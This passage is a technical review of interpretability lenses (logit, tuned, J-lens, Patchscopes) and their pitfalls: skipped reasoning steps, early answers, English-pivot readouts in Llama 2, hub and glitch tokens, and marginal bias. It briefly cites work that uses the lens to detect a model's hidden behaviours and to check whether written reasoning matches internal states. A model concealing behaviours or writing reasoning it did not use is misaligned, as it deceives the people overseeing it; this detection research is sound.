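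That explanation may be incomplete. Yan and colleagues also prove that if hidden states follow a normal distribution, the correlational matrix equals the J-lens matrix, which is the average first-order effect of h on y. In that case, a correlational fit and a causal one would skip equally often. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real hidden states are far from normally distributed, partly because of their massive activations. The two matrices can therefore differ, but nobody has shown that this difference causes skipping.

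The lenses differ in other ways too. The J-lens also counts effects on later positions, where the model may well write "Mars", but Gurnee and colleagues say their qualitative results hold when those positions are excluded. The tuned lens has a constant term and a different loss, and either could contribute.

None of this applies to the plain logit lens, which has no trained map. It can show "red" early only if the state already points in the output direction for "red".

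*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) checks whether the intermediate entity in a model's written reasoning matches the one in its hidden states. One way it looks for the entity in the hidden states is to apply a tuned lens at every layer. If the lens skips an entity that the model did use, the model will seem to have written down a step it never took. The design reduces this risk by requiring the entity to show up at only one layer, and by applying the lens to the last token of the question's subject, where the next token is seldom the answer.

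### Other explanations of an early answer

The model may have the answer early. Texts about the fourth planet often mention its colour, so the model could associate the two directly, without using "Mars" as an intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) calls it a shortcut when a model can answer from only part of the question. One way to test for this is to remove the words that identify the planet and see whether the model still answers "red".

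The best evidence for early answers inside the model comes from Liu and colleagues, who used Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. Patchscopes copies a hidden state into a second prompt, where it replaces a name that the model has to describe, and the model's description shows what the state contained. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions that chain two, three or four facts, and kept only the questions for which the model correctly answered both the full question and each fact on its own.

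On the 275 four-fact questions that Llama 3 answered, the final answer first became readable at the question's last token at layer 4.2 on average. The first intermediate entity became readable later, at layer 5.6, at the token that names the question's subject. At the last token, the three intermediate entities appeared after the answer and in reverse order, with the third at layer 6.1, the second at layer 13.2 and the first at layer 19.4.

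Liu and colleagues report no such inversion on two-fact questions, but this result depends on which token one reads. In Llama 3, the intermediate entity appeared at layer 4.6 at the subject token, before the answer appeared at layer 10.1 at the last token. At the last token, the intermediate entity appeared only at layer 11.8, after the answer. Someone who read only the last token would have concluded that the model skipped a step that it had taken at the subject token.

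Patchscopes also has weaknesses. Its descriptions of early states are noisy, so Liu and colleagues filtered them, though the four-fact result in Llama 3 held under every filter. The model also continues to process the copied state, so some of the computation could happen after the copy.

One experiment tested whether the early answers matter by replacing individual activations with ones from a run with noise added to the question's subject. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than disrupting the subject token did. In Llama 3, disrupting those layers had a much weaker effect. Llama 3, the stronger model, therefore seems to hold early traces of the answer without relying on them much.

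*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found the opposite order in models trained on chained questions, such as who is the instructor of the teacher of someone's advisor. Interventions showed that shallower layers handled the earlier links in the chain and deeper layers the later ones. According to Liu and colleagues, the training data was synthetic, so direct associations between the start and end of a chain were presumably rarer than in ordinary text, which could explain the difference.

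A readout may also show the right answer when the state holds only the type of answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens can predict early on what kind of token will come next, and that it then shows the most likely token of that kind.

The multiple-choice experiments by Gupta and colleagues support this. In the first half of each model, the valid options rose to the top of the tuned lens's list, and the model selected one of them later. On a sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer in Pythia-6.9B, regardless of the model's final answer. For every text the model eventually labels positive, such a readout matches the final answer from early on, even though the model has not yet selected an answer.

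They confirmed the two phases without the lens by copying states from the sentiment task into a run where the model had to answer with A, B, C or D. The model still answered with a letter when the copied state came from an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the state came from a layer after the transition.

The remaining possibility is that the lens misreads a direction, as in the two-dimensional example in the previous section. Unlike skipping learned in training, this could happen to the plain lens.

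Three changes to the Mars prompt would tell these explanations apart. A researcher could ask about the eighth planet, Neptune, which is blue. They could ask how many moons the fourth planet has. Or they could leave the prompt alone and swap "Mars" for "Neptune" inside the hidden state, at the layer where "red" first appears. The explanations predict:

| Explanation of the early "red" | Early readout for Neptune's colour | Early readout for the number of moons | Model's output after the swap |
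|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the answer by direct association | blue | a number | red |
| The trained map combines the planet with the question | blue | a number | blue |
| The state holds only the type of answer | still red | a number, the same for every planet | red, as there is no "Mars" to swap yet |
| The lens misreads Mars as "red" | another token, not necessarily blue | still red | blue |

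The swap is the only one of the three that can distinguish a real shortcut from a trained map that performs the step itself. Gurnee and colleagues ran such swaps on two-hop questions and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer. Direct association is therefore unlikely to be the general explanation for Sonnet 4.5, though it could still apply to a question as familiar as the colour of Mars.

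### From the first correct readout to the final one

Even when the correct answer appears early, it may not stay on top in later layers. Kongmanee (2025) measured this in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, using the plain logit lens on GPT-2. Kongmanee gave the model several documents and a question that only one of them answers, then recorded the layer where the correct token first ranked first in the readout and the layer from which it stayed there. If the correct token reaches the top at layer 7 but stays there only from layer 11, the gap is four layers.

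The correct token usually first appeared in the middle or later layers. Over ten runs, the gap between the layer where it first appeared and the layer where it settled followed an approximately inverted U, smallest when the relevant document came first or last and largest when it was in the middle. Moving the document to the middle hardly changed when the correct token first appeared, but the token took many more layers to settle. Kongmanee concludes that the model has to refine its prediction more when the relevant information is in the middle of a long context.

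The measure does not show that GPT-2 had computed the answer by the first of the two layers. The correct token is in the documents, so it may top a readout as one candidate among several, and looking for the first match in any layer favours these chance matches. A useful control, like the unrelated concept in *Silent Dissent*, would measure how early a wrong answer from one of the other documents reaches the top. The gap exists only where the final answer is correct, and GPT-2 answered fewer questions correctly when the relevant document was in the middle, so the curve may compare different sets of questions. It also leaves out every case in which later layers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

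## Disagreement with the model's actual next token

The logit lens matches the model's output at the last layer by construction, but at earlier layers it often ranks a different token first. Whether that is an error depends on how one interprets the readout.

If a readout is a forecast of the model's output, every mismatch is a mistake. Belrose and colleagues take this view, calling readouts latent predictions and training the tuned lens to predict the model's output. For Lincroft and colleagues, a readout shows what information is present at a layer, and later layers may overwrite a token that ranked first at layer 10. On this view, mismatches are expected because the computation has not finished.

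Suppose Llama 2 is translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The logit lens shows "flower" in the middle layers, and the model then outputs 花. "Flower" is the wrong prediction of the output, but it may well describe the middle-layer state accurately, since the model could have determined the concept before the language.

Someone could use the second view to excuse any failure, though. On the Mars prompt in the previous section, the logit lens showed fragments such as "vah", and someone could always claim that the state held something related to "vah". A wrong token is evidence of content only if it fits the prompt and changes when the prompt changes. Agreement can also be misleading. On the same prompt, the tuned lens agreed with the model early but pushed "Mars" down its list of tokens. Top-1 agreement and KL divergence therefore measure how well a lens predicts the model's output,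 but give little evidence of whether it reports the content correctly.

### Models on which the lens fails

On GPT-2 the readouts move gradually toward the final answer, which is a large part of why the method caught on. It worked less well on the next open models. Belrose and colleagues ran the lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B with part of the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need" and found nothing interpretable before layer 21, even though they used a variant that keeps the model's last layer. nostalgebraist had devised that variant because the plain lens did so badly on GPT-Neo models.

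The tuned lens gave plausible predictions for the same passage well before layer 21, so the plain lens missed information that was there. The plain lens fails on either view, because its readouts neither predict the output nor show anything recognisable.

The lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token is often the input token, the word the model has just read. After "the cat sat", for example, the lens would show "sat" again instead of a likely next word such as "on". The state at that position presumably does represent the current word, so the readout may be accurate, but a researcher learns nothing new from it. If the correct next token happens to be the same as the current one, the readout can also be mistaken for a very early correct prediction.

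Using the same matrix for input and output explains why the readout repeats the input token before the first layer, but not why the repetition continues in later layers. GPT-2 also shares its matrix, and most of the repetition disappears after one layer.

### Agreement in current models

Measurements on newer models use different texts and different definitions of agreement, so their numbers are hard to compare.

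*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, reports the median KL divergence at each layer of five models, measured where the model's reply begins. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems and measured KL divergence and the overlap between the readout's top five tokens and the model's top five. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) covers two models that take speech as input, and counts a match when the model's top token is among the readout's top three.

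Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, had six open models continue nine prompts and recorded the layer at which each token settled. A token has settled at a layer if the readout ranks the model's final choice first at that layer and every later one.

| Model | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and four others | Median KL divergence | Below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers | *Surrogate Fidelity* |
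| Llama 3.1 70B | KL divergence and top-five overlap | Both start to improve around the middle layer | Csordás and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tokens settled before the last quarter of the layers | 67% | Hu |
| gpt-oss-20B | Tokens settled before the last quarter of the layers | 15% | Hu |
| Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo2-32B | Top-1 agreement | Almost none until the final layers | Lombardo and colleagues |
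| Qwen2.5-Omni (speech) | Model's first choice in the readout's top three | 40% in the middle layers, then close to 100% | *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* |
| Kimi-Audio (speech) | Model's first choice in the readout's top three | 0% before layer 19, then close to 100% | *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* |

The two seemingly contradictory results for Llama-3.1-8B can both be true because KL divergence is sensitive to differences in confidence that don't affect top-1 agreement. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% and the readout gives it 40%, with the remaining tokens in the same proportions. The top tokens agree, but the KL divergence is about 0.7 nats, seven times the threshold.

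The 67% is probably too high for ordinary text. Hu always chose the most probable next token and gave the models no chat formatting, which can make a model repeat itself. In one passage of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used only 45 different tokens. The next token in a loop is easy to predict, so a readout may well get it right earlier than usual. Some of the other models also repeated themselves, but in all five of them more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers.

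The share of settled tokens can understate agreement. A readout can match the model's final choice at one layer, lose it at the next and recover it later, but Hu's measure counts the token as settled only from the last recovery onward. Three-quarters of the way through gpt-oss-20B, top-1 agreement was therefore at least 15%.

Hu also found that readouts become concentrated on a few tokens around the middle of the network, before the top token settles, so the top token of a confident readout can still differ from the model's actual next token.

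Agreement also depends on the number of possible tokens. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, reports that the readout's top token often matches the model's in early layers, while the KL divergence falls clearly only in later ones. The study concludes that these models often fix their top prediction well before the end and then adjust their confidence. However, proteins are built from about twenty amino acids, so a readout that contains little information about the particular protein will match far more often than one over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

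*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) found that the lens readout matched the output of the small model Qwen3-0.6B 95.7% of the time once the rank of the text's actual next token had settled. Rathi followed that rank through 28 layers and took the readout at the first layer where the rank stayed exactly the same for five layers in a row. But a token whose rank never stabilised counted as settling at the last layer, where the lens agrees with the output by construction. Proper nouns settled at layer 27.9 on average and had 100% agreement, while conjunctions settled around layer 22 and had 84.6%. The 95.7% figure shows that little changes once a rank has stopped moving, which is a much weaker finding than 95.7% agreement in the middle of the network. Rathi left the layers below 10 out of the averages as unreliable.

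### Unfinished computation or faulty decoding

When a logit-lens readout from a middle layer disagrees with the model's output, either the model has not yet computed its answer or the lens cannot decode the state. Adding a trained correction to the lens gives a rough estimate of how much each contributes to the disagreement.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives top-1 accuracy for both lenses on 204,800 tokens in a model with 12 layers, numbered from 0:

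| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |

At these layers the correction adds between 6 and 8 percentage points, but the tuned lens's own accuracy rises by more than 13 points between layers 5 and 8. Those three layers must add something that no trained affine map extracted at layer 5, so much of the early shortfall in this model seems to come from unfinished computation. If accuracy here means matching the text's actual next token, a lens can't be expected to reach 100%, because the model itself often predicts the wrong token. That would change the size of the shortfall at each layer but not the comparison between the lenses.

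In the larger models that Lombardo and colleagues measured, by contrast, faulty decoding accounts for a good part of the mismatch in the early layers, since a trained correction helped so much there. Even the corrected lens missed most of the time, though.

Csordás and colleagues provide evidence about unfinished computation without using a lens. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effects. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected what later layers computed, including at later positions in the text. Layers in the second half still mattered for the current prediction, but skipping one had little effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, and the second half turns it into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens also starts to agree with the output at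 around the midpoint.

If that is right, a next-token prediction read from the first half of the network is premature, however good the lens. But the results come mainly from ten mathematics problems, and even if the layers change role midway, the lens could still be failing to decode the earlier ones. Those layers probably do contain readable content, given what probes and tuned lenses find there.

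The wrong tokens can also help show whether an early readout reflects a partly formed answer. Gupta and colleagues found that the logit lens's top tokens in early layers come mostly from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They note that this less frequent group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so most top tokens would come from it if they were picked more or less at random. If the model were halfway to its answer, the top tokens should be related to that answer.

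Some disagreement concerns the format of the answer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) had models classify news as real or fake by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word instead of a letter. One remedy, which the study also used, is to compare only the probabilities of "A" and "B". But one letter will score higher even if both rank in the tens of thousands, and the difference may then reflect only a slight bias of the lens toward that letter. The study relies on the upper layers, where the letters appear.

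### Candidates that later layers suppress

Disagreement near the end of the network is easier to interpret because the lens decodes the hidden states there fairly well. If a token gains probability and then loses it, the last layers may have suppressed it.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the logit lens to track the probability of a word that a 28-layer model has been instructed not to use. The probability stays near zero through layer 21 and then rises, whether or not the model follows the instruction. It keeps rising until the end when the model uses the word, but peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the model avoids it.

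Using the layer 25 readout to predict the next token would wrongly give the forbidden word in the successful cases. The readout still seems correct as a description of the layer's content, because the word was a serious candidate before the last layers lowered its probability. Sorting the cases by outcome ensures that the two curves end at different values, but it would not necessarily produce a peak and a fall. In the study's runs without the instruction, the curves for the two groups rose almost identically. The late drop therefore depends on the instruction and is unlikely to be an artifact of the lens at those layers.

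*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* goes further, concluding that models often compute the right letter count and then suppress it in the last layers. Its prompts have the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3. The models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet in most layers, probes could identify the correct count from the state at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy, whether or not the model answered correctly.

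To locate the suppression, it used the logit lens to measure the gap between the probability of the model's wrong answer and that of the correct one. It treats a widening gap as suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30%. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers are spread almost evenly over the counts, the rise was about 7%. The study also attributes suppression of the correct answer to individual parts of the last two layers:

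| Part of the model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, second-to-last layer | 4% | negligible |
| Attention, last layer | 9% | 0.2% |
| Multilayer perceptron, last layer | 8% | 7.5% |

These numbers are weaker evidence of suppression than they seem. They come from about 100 prompts per model, all of which the model answered wrongly. The wrong answer must therefore end up ahead of the correct count, so a gap between them has to open at some layer. If the lens gives every possible count a probability near zero until the last few layers, the gap can only open there, even if the correct count never led. The results would show suppression only if the correct count led at some layer and then fell behind, or at least lost probability of its own, as the forbidden word did.

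The probes' accuracy fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Another possible explanation is therefore that some of the information is lost between the word and the end of the prompt, before the last layers can suppress it.

Better evidence comes from activation patching. The study ran Qwen2.5-3B on a prompt with an altered word or letter and replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output from the original prompt. Most heads had little effect or moved the model toward the original count, but one head in the final layer moved it away by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. This test avoids the selection problem because it used only prompts on which the model favoured the correct count, and it measures the final output instead of intermediate readouts. At least one late component seems to work against the correct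 answer, but the test does not establish whether it causes most of the errors.

Halawi and colleagues, whose work Belrose and colleagues build on, used the logit lens in 2023 to study how models process worked examples in the prompt. When the examples had wrong labels, intermediate readouts were often more accurate than the model's final answer, because the later layers increasingly followed the false pattern. The disagreement is useful here because a lens that matched the output at every layer would have hidden the effect.

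### English words before Chinese ones

The best-known disagreement of this kind involves language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, early 2024) tested whether Llama 2 passes through English when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. Llama 2's training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese.

They needed prompts with one obvious next word that belongs to only one language. Chinese suited this well because many Chinese words are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, and they picked 139 whose English translations are also single tokens. In the translation task, the prompt contains four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word without one. In the other two tasks, the model has to repeat a Chinese word or fill the gap in a Chinese sentence. At the last token of each prompt, they recorded the logit-lens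 probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent at each layer of the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and declined again, while the Chinese word's rose slowly and exceeded it in about the last five layers. All three model sizes showed this pattern. In the repetition task, the Chinese word rose together with the English one, but for French, German and Russian the English word still rose first.

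Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no particular language but lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. In this account, English is a pivot in a semantic sense, but the model doesn't produce the English word internally. They reject the literal version of the popular interpretation that the model thinks in English and translates at the last moment.

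The logit lens alone can't be used to distinguish between the two accounts. Its output is always tokens, so even a language-independent concept has to appear as a word in some language. In a model trained on nearly 700 times as much English as Chinese, that word would probably be English. We would therefore expect to see "flower" in the middle layers under either account.

Wendler and colleagues looked for further evidence in token energy, their measure of how far a state points in directions that affect the token scores. They scaled it so that a typical token's own output vector scores 100%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30%, just as Chinese overtook English. So most of a middle state lies in directions that don't affect the lens's token scores, and these could hold content beyond the English word. But the final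 state also reaches only about 30%, and the lens decodes that state perfectly. Low token energy is therefore compatible with a separate space of concepts but is not strong evidence for one.

They also plotted the states' paths on a two-dimensional map, where the paths pass a cluster of English words before they reach the Chinese ones. The distances on the map come from the logit lens's probabilities, so the plot is not independent evidence for the finding.

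Tokenisation may explain part of the pattern. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. In the repetition task, languages with more single-token words deviated more from the English-first pattern. When a language has no single token for a word, the English token may be the only complete word the lens can show. This comparison involves only four languages, which differ in many other ways.

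Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would skip the English word, just as it skipped "Mars", and so hide the effect they were looking for. The tuned lens would still score better by the usual measures, because its readouts would agree with the model's output at more layers.

The pattern appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as well as Llama 2, on the Chinese prompt about the opposite of "small". The J-lens would be a useful comparison on a larger set of such prompts because it is not trained to reproduce the model's output, though its readouts are also limited to tokens.

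Words with two meanings in English could help distinguish the accounts. German has "Kranich" for the bird and "Kran" for the machine, and English calls both "crane". Chinese also has different words for the two, so a model translating from German to Chinese could not reliably choose the right one if its middle layers held only the English word. Reliably correct translations would therefore show that those layers hold more than the English word. To test whether the English word plays any part, a researcher would have to remove it from the model's internal state and check whether the translation is still correct.

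## Tokens that recur across unrelated prompts

A readout with "the" at the top could be a reasonable guess about one particular text. If the same layer also ranks "the" first for texts about Mars, spiders and arithmetic, the readout reveals little about any of them. Such recurring tokens can have very different origins:

- Common words and punctuation can follow almost any text, and some lenses raise their scores whatever the hidden state contains.
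- Rare or poorly trained vocabulary items may have output vectors that happen to point along a direction shared by all states at a layer.
- Some tokens recur because the model performs the same computation on many prompts, for example when it looks for a greatest common divisor.

Only the last kind is evidence about the model's reasoning, and researchers can seldom identify the kind from a single readout. In the Gemma 3 4B example from *J-Space*, the lower of the plotted layers gave "been", "not" and "a" after "the animal that spins webs has". All three words can follow "has", so they could be early guesses or noise. Researchers have to compare readouts from many prompts to find out which.

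### Marginal bias

Belrose and colleagues compare averages. For each token v, they average the readout's probability over all positions in a corpus, which gives q_ℓ(v) for layer ℓ, and do the same for the model's output, which gives p(v). Marginal bias is the KL divergence between these two averages:

marginal bias = Σ_v p(v) log₂( p(v) / q_ℓ(v) )

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a marginal bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even in the variant that keeps the model's last layer. At 4 bits, the tokens GPT-Neo produces are, on a weighted geometric average, one sixteenth as probable in the readouts as in the output. At 5 bits, they are one thirty-second as probable. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, or about half a percent on the same kind of average, although one is 75 times the size of the other.

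Because the formula weights each token by p(v), the number mostly reflects common tokens to which the lens gives too little probability. The surplus probability could be concentrated on ten tokens or spread over forty thousand, so the number does not measure how strongly a few tokens recur, although it is easy to misread that way.

Gupta and colleagues report that the ten most frequent tokens make up 23 to 25% of English Wikipedia, the next 90 another 16 to 20%, and the next 900 another 16 to 21%. If GPT-Neo's average output had similar proportions, a lens that gave all 50,257 tokens the same average probability would, by a rough calculation, have a marginal bias of roughly 4 bits. Differences in frequency within each group would raise that somewhat. A bias of 4 to 5 bits is therefore about what one would expect from a lens that favours no particular token. It is evidence that the lens is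 badly biased, but not that any particular token keeps recurring.

A low marginal bias does not guarantee a good lens either. A lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the average word frequencies would have zero bias. So although the tuned lens has a much lower bias than the logit lens, this does not by itself show that it extracts more information from the hidden state.

### Can a biased readout be a belief?

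Belrose and colleagues argue that the logit lens's marginal bias rules out interpreting its readouts across layers as a vague initial belief about the next token that the model revises as evidence comes in.

The argument that the logit lens is biased rests on a property of rational belief. A forecaster who expects to raise the probability of "the" from 1% to 4% by tomorrow should say 4% today. A rational forecaster's revisions can therefore be large, but their direction must be unpredictable. The logit lens violates this condition, because anyone who knows its bias can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers.

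Such a forecaster would also lose money on bets priced at its own probabilities. Suppose a layer gives "the" an average probability of 0.25%, and the true frequency is 4%. Then 1,000 tickets that each pay one dollar if the next token is "the" cost $2.50, and about 40 of them win. Belrose and colleagues refer here to Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee the forecaster a loss, but this bettor profits only on average and could lose on a particular text.

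If a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 4% happen 4% of the time, then its average forecast for "the" must equal the actual frequency of "the". Any two calibrated forecasters therefore agree on average, however different their information. This holds for readouts from different layers even though later layers can overwrite what earlier ones wrote. A large marginal bias therefore means that the readout or the output is miscalibrated, and the close agreement between two very different Pythia models suggests that the outputs of well-trained models are not the problem.

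A lens can be right on average and still predictably wrong on a particular kind of text, so removing the average bias would not turn its readouts into beliefs. When Llama 2 translates into Chinese, the English word gains probability in the middle layers and loses it near the end, and someone who knew this could predict the drop each time. In a corpus with few such translations, these cases would hardly affect the average bias.

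The argument also applies to the lens and not to the model, since GPT-Neo's state at layer 10 might encode a perfectly calibrated prediction that the output layer decodes with the wrong offset. And it doesn't count against a researcher who reads "flower" as a description of what the state contains rather than a prediction of the next token.

### Hub tokens

The output layer scores a token by the dot product of its output vector, w_v, with the normalised state, h. If μ is the average normalised state at a layer, the score splits into two parts:

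w_v · h = w_v · μ + w_v · (h − μ)

The first part is the same for every prompt, so a token whose output vector points along μ gets a boost to its logit every time. The boost is larger if the output vector is longer. In the two-dimensional example, the shared offset pushed "the" to the top in this way.

A token that is close to very many states is called a hub. The term comes from the study of high-dimensional data, where a few points are often near neighbours of a huge number of others. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran 50,000 fragments of 20 words from each of three text collections through the models. They called a token a hub if it was among the model's ten most probable next tokens for at least 100 fragments.

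All five models had around 500 hubs on each collection. In Pythia-6.9B, the most frequent hub was in the top ten for 11,715 of the 50,000 fragments from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The leading hubs were the newline, "and", "the", the comma and "in", and the list was much the same in every model.

These hubs look harmless. Across models and collections, a hub's count correlated with the token's frequency in the text at 0.63 or more. The models were also more often right when their first choice was a hub. On the Pile fragments, Pythia's accuracy was 39% for hubs and 28% for other tokens. Pythia seems to have learned the link between hub counts and token frequency during training, since hubs appeared in early checkpoints but the correlation was stronger in later ones.

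Nielsen and colleagues also conclude that the hubs adapt to the kind of text. Pythia's hubs on the Pile correlated at 0.71 with token frequencies in the Pile, but at only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books. Some of this drop may occur because the book collection is entirely in lower case. A token such as "The" can therefore be a hub on the Pile but never appear in the books.

Other comparisons gave junk hubs:

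| What is compared | Measure | Typical hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Final states with output vectors | Softmax of the dot product | Frequent tokens such as "and", "the" and the comma |
| Output vectors with each other | Euclidean distance, normalised Euclidean distance, or softmax of the dot product | Mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces, "madeupword0000" and "addCriterion" |
| Final states with each other | Euclidean distance, plain or normalised | Text fragments with no meaningful relation to their neighbours |

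Cosine similarity ranks neighbours in the same order as normalised Euclidean distance, so researchers who look up a token's nearest neighbours by cosine should expect some junk. The results also depend on what is compared, since the softmax of the dot product gives sensible hubs when states are compared with tokens but junk when tokens are compared with each other.

Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the concentration of distances. Among random points in 300 dimensions, nearly all pairs are about equally far apart (around 25 units in their illustration, and never under 20). A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others without resembling them. They treat 1 − p(v | x) as a distance, where p(v | x) is the probability of token v after text x, and prove that this distance concentrates as the number of dimensions grows only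 if the probabilities become uniform.

The proof is less reassuring than the measurements. The top ten tokens depend only on how the probabilities are ranked, and flattening the probabilities until they are almost uniform doesn't change the ranking. The distances would then concentrate, but the hubs would be exactly the same tokens. As Nielsen and colleagues note, concentration also cannot explain every junk hub, because junk hubs appeared in OLMo, Mistral and Llama even though the Euclidean distances between output vectors did not concentrate.

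The main limitation for the logit lens is that the study used final states, the ones for which training shaped the output vectors. Intermediate states go through the same dot product, but they have a different average μ and may contain massive activations that the last layers remove. It is not yet known whether their hubs are still sensible, but repeating the same count at every layer could answer this.

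### Rare and poorly trained tokens

There is reason to expect some junk hubs in the middle of a network. Training lowers the score of a token that never comes next, but only on final states, because the output layer is applied only to those. Nothing keeps the token's score low on intermediate states. If the average state at layer 10 happens to align partly with the token's output vector, the token will rank high on every prompt. This explanation is inferred from how training works, and there is little evidence for it.

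Many vocabularies contain candidates for these recurring tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat a token, spell it out, and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895 among the 182,517 tokens of three vocabularies, about 4%. When a user asked one OpenAI model about "TheNitrome", a single token in its vocabulary, the model talked about curry. When the name was written as "The Nitrome", which is several tokens, the model correctly described a game studio.

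Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens cluster together in the embedding space. In a model that uses the same matrix for input and output, an intermediate state that pointed toward such a cluster would raise the scores of many of the cluster's tokens at once. But their tests examined what models write and did not use a lens. A token can fail the spelling test and still have a well-trained output vector, so the count does not estimate how many tokens could become junk hubs.

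The rare tokens that Gupta and colleagues found at the top of early logit-lens readouts are not evidence of junk hubs either. They counted only how often the top token came from the rarest frequency group, and that group is large enough for every top token to be different. Their count therefore can't show whether the top token is a different odd fragment on each prompt, which is a sign of failed decoding, or the same fragment on every prompt, which would indicate a shared offset or an outlier dimension.

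Unfamiliar tokens can also be meaningful. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used the logit lens to look for words related to a model's hidden behaviours. Chinese, Japanese and German terms dominated the lists of the 100 highest-ranked tokens, so the study counted translations of the relevant words as hits. Discarding all non-English tokens as noise would have removed some of those hits.

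### Frequent tokens in early layers

The most prominent claim about recurring tokens is Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that language models begin with statistical guesses. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and recorded the top token at each layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early top tokens changed by the last layer. They argue that relying on word frequencies is the best a model can do before it has gathered any context.

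Gupta and colleagues measured this with the tuned lens, and the plain logit lens gives the opposite result. They attribute the reversal to the plain lens's poor decoding, which is plausible, but that leaves the tuned lens as the only evidence for the finding. The tuned lens can produce frequent tokens from its trained constant (the bias term) alone, even if the state contains no information, so the guesses may come from the lens rather than the model.

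Gupta and colleagues considered this possibility and offer three reasons to reject it.

In Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens gave each token about the same average probability at intermediate layers as the model does in its final output, so it does not give frequent tokens extra weight. The same token could still rank first in every readout, because it needs only a small lead. For example, a lens that always returned the model's average probabilities would match those averages exactly. If "the" had the highest average, at 5%, it would rank first every time.

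They also point out that frequent tokens dominate only in early layers, even though every layer's lens has the same training loss. This doesn't separate the explanations either. The states at later layers contain more information about the next token, so a lens relies less on its bias term there, and the dominance of frequent tokens would decline under either explanation.

In the last control, Gupta and colleagues retrained the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, so it counted about as much as a far rarer word. In early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top token. They take this as evidence that the information is in the states.

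If the weight applies only to the term for "the" in the KL divergence, a fully trained lens should give "the" about 1,000 times less probability relative to other tokens, whatever the state contains. But "the" remained near the top, which suggests that the lens did not reach this optimum. One reason could be that frequent tokens share a direction in Pythia's unembedding matrix, as they do in GPT-OSS-120B's. A bias term that learns to raise "and" and the comma would then also raise "the". Reducing the weight of all frequent tokens at once would be a better test.

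A weaker form of the finding holds. At Pythia's first layer, about 20% of the top tokens from the frequent group matched the final prediction. A lens that always ranked the same token first would very likely match less often, since the ten most frequent tokens together make up only 33% of final predictions. The lens's output must therefore depend on something in the state, perhaps the current word and which common words tend to follow it.

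*Darkness Visible* supports the same conclusion for a smaller model. Applied to the embeddings, before any layer has run, the tuned lens was right for 3.5% of tokens. Always guessing "the" would do roughly as well, since "the" makes up about 4 to 5% of Wikipedia tokens, according to Gupta and colleagues. After the first layer, the tuned lens was right for 9.0%.

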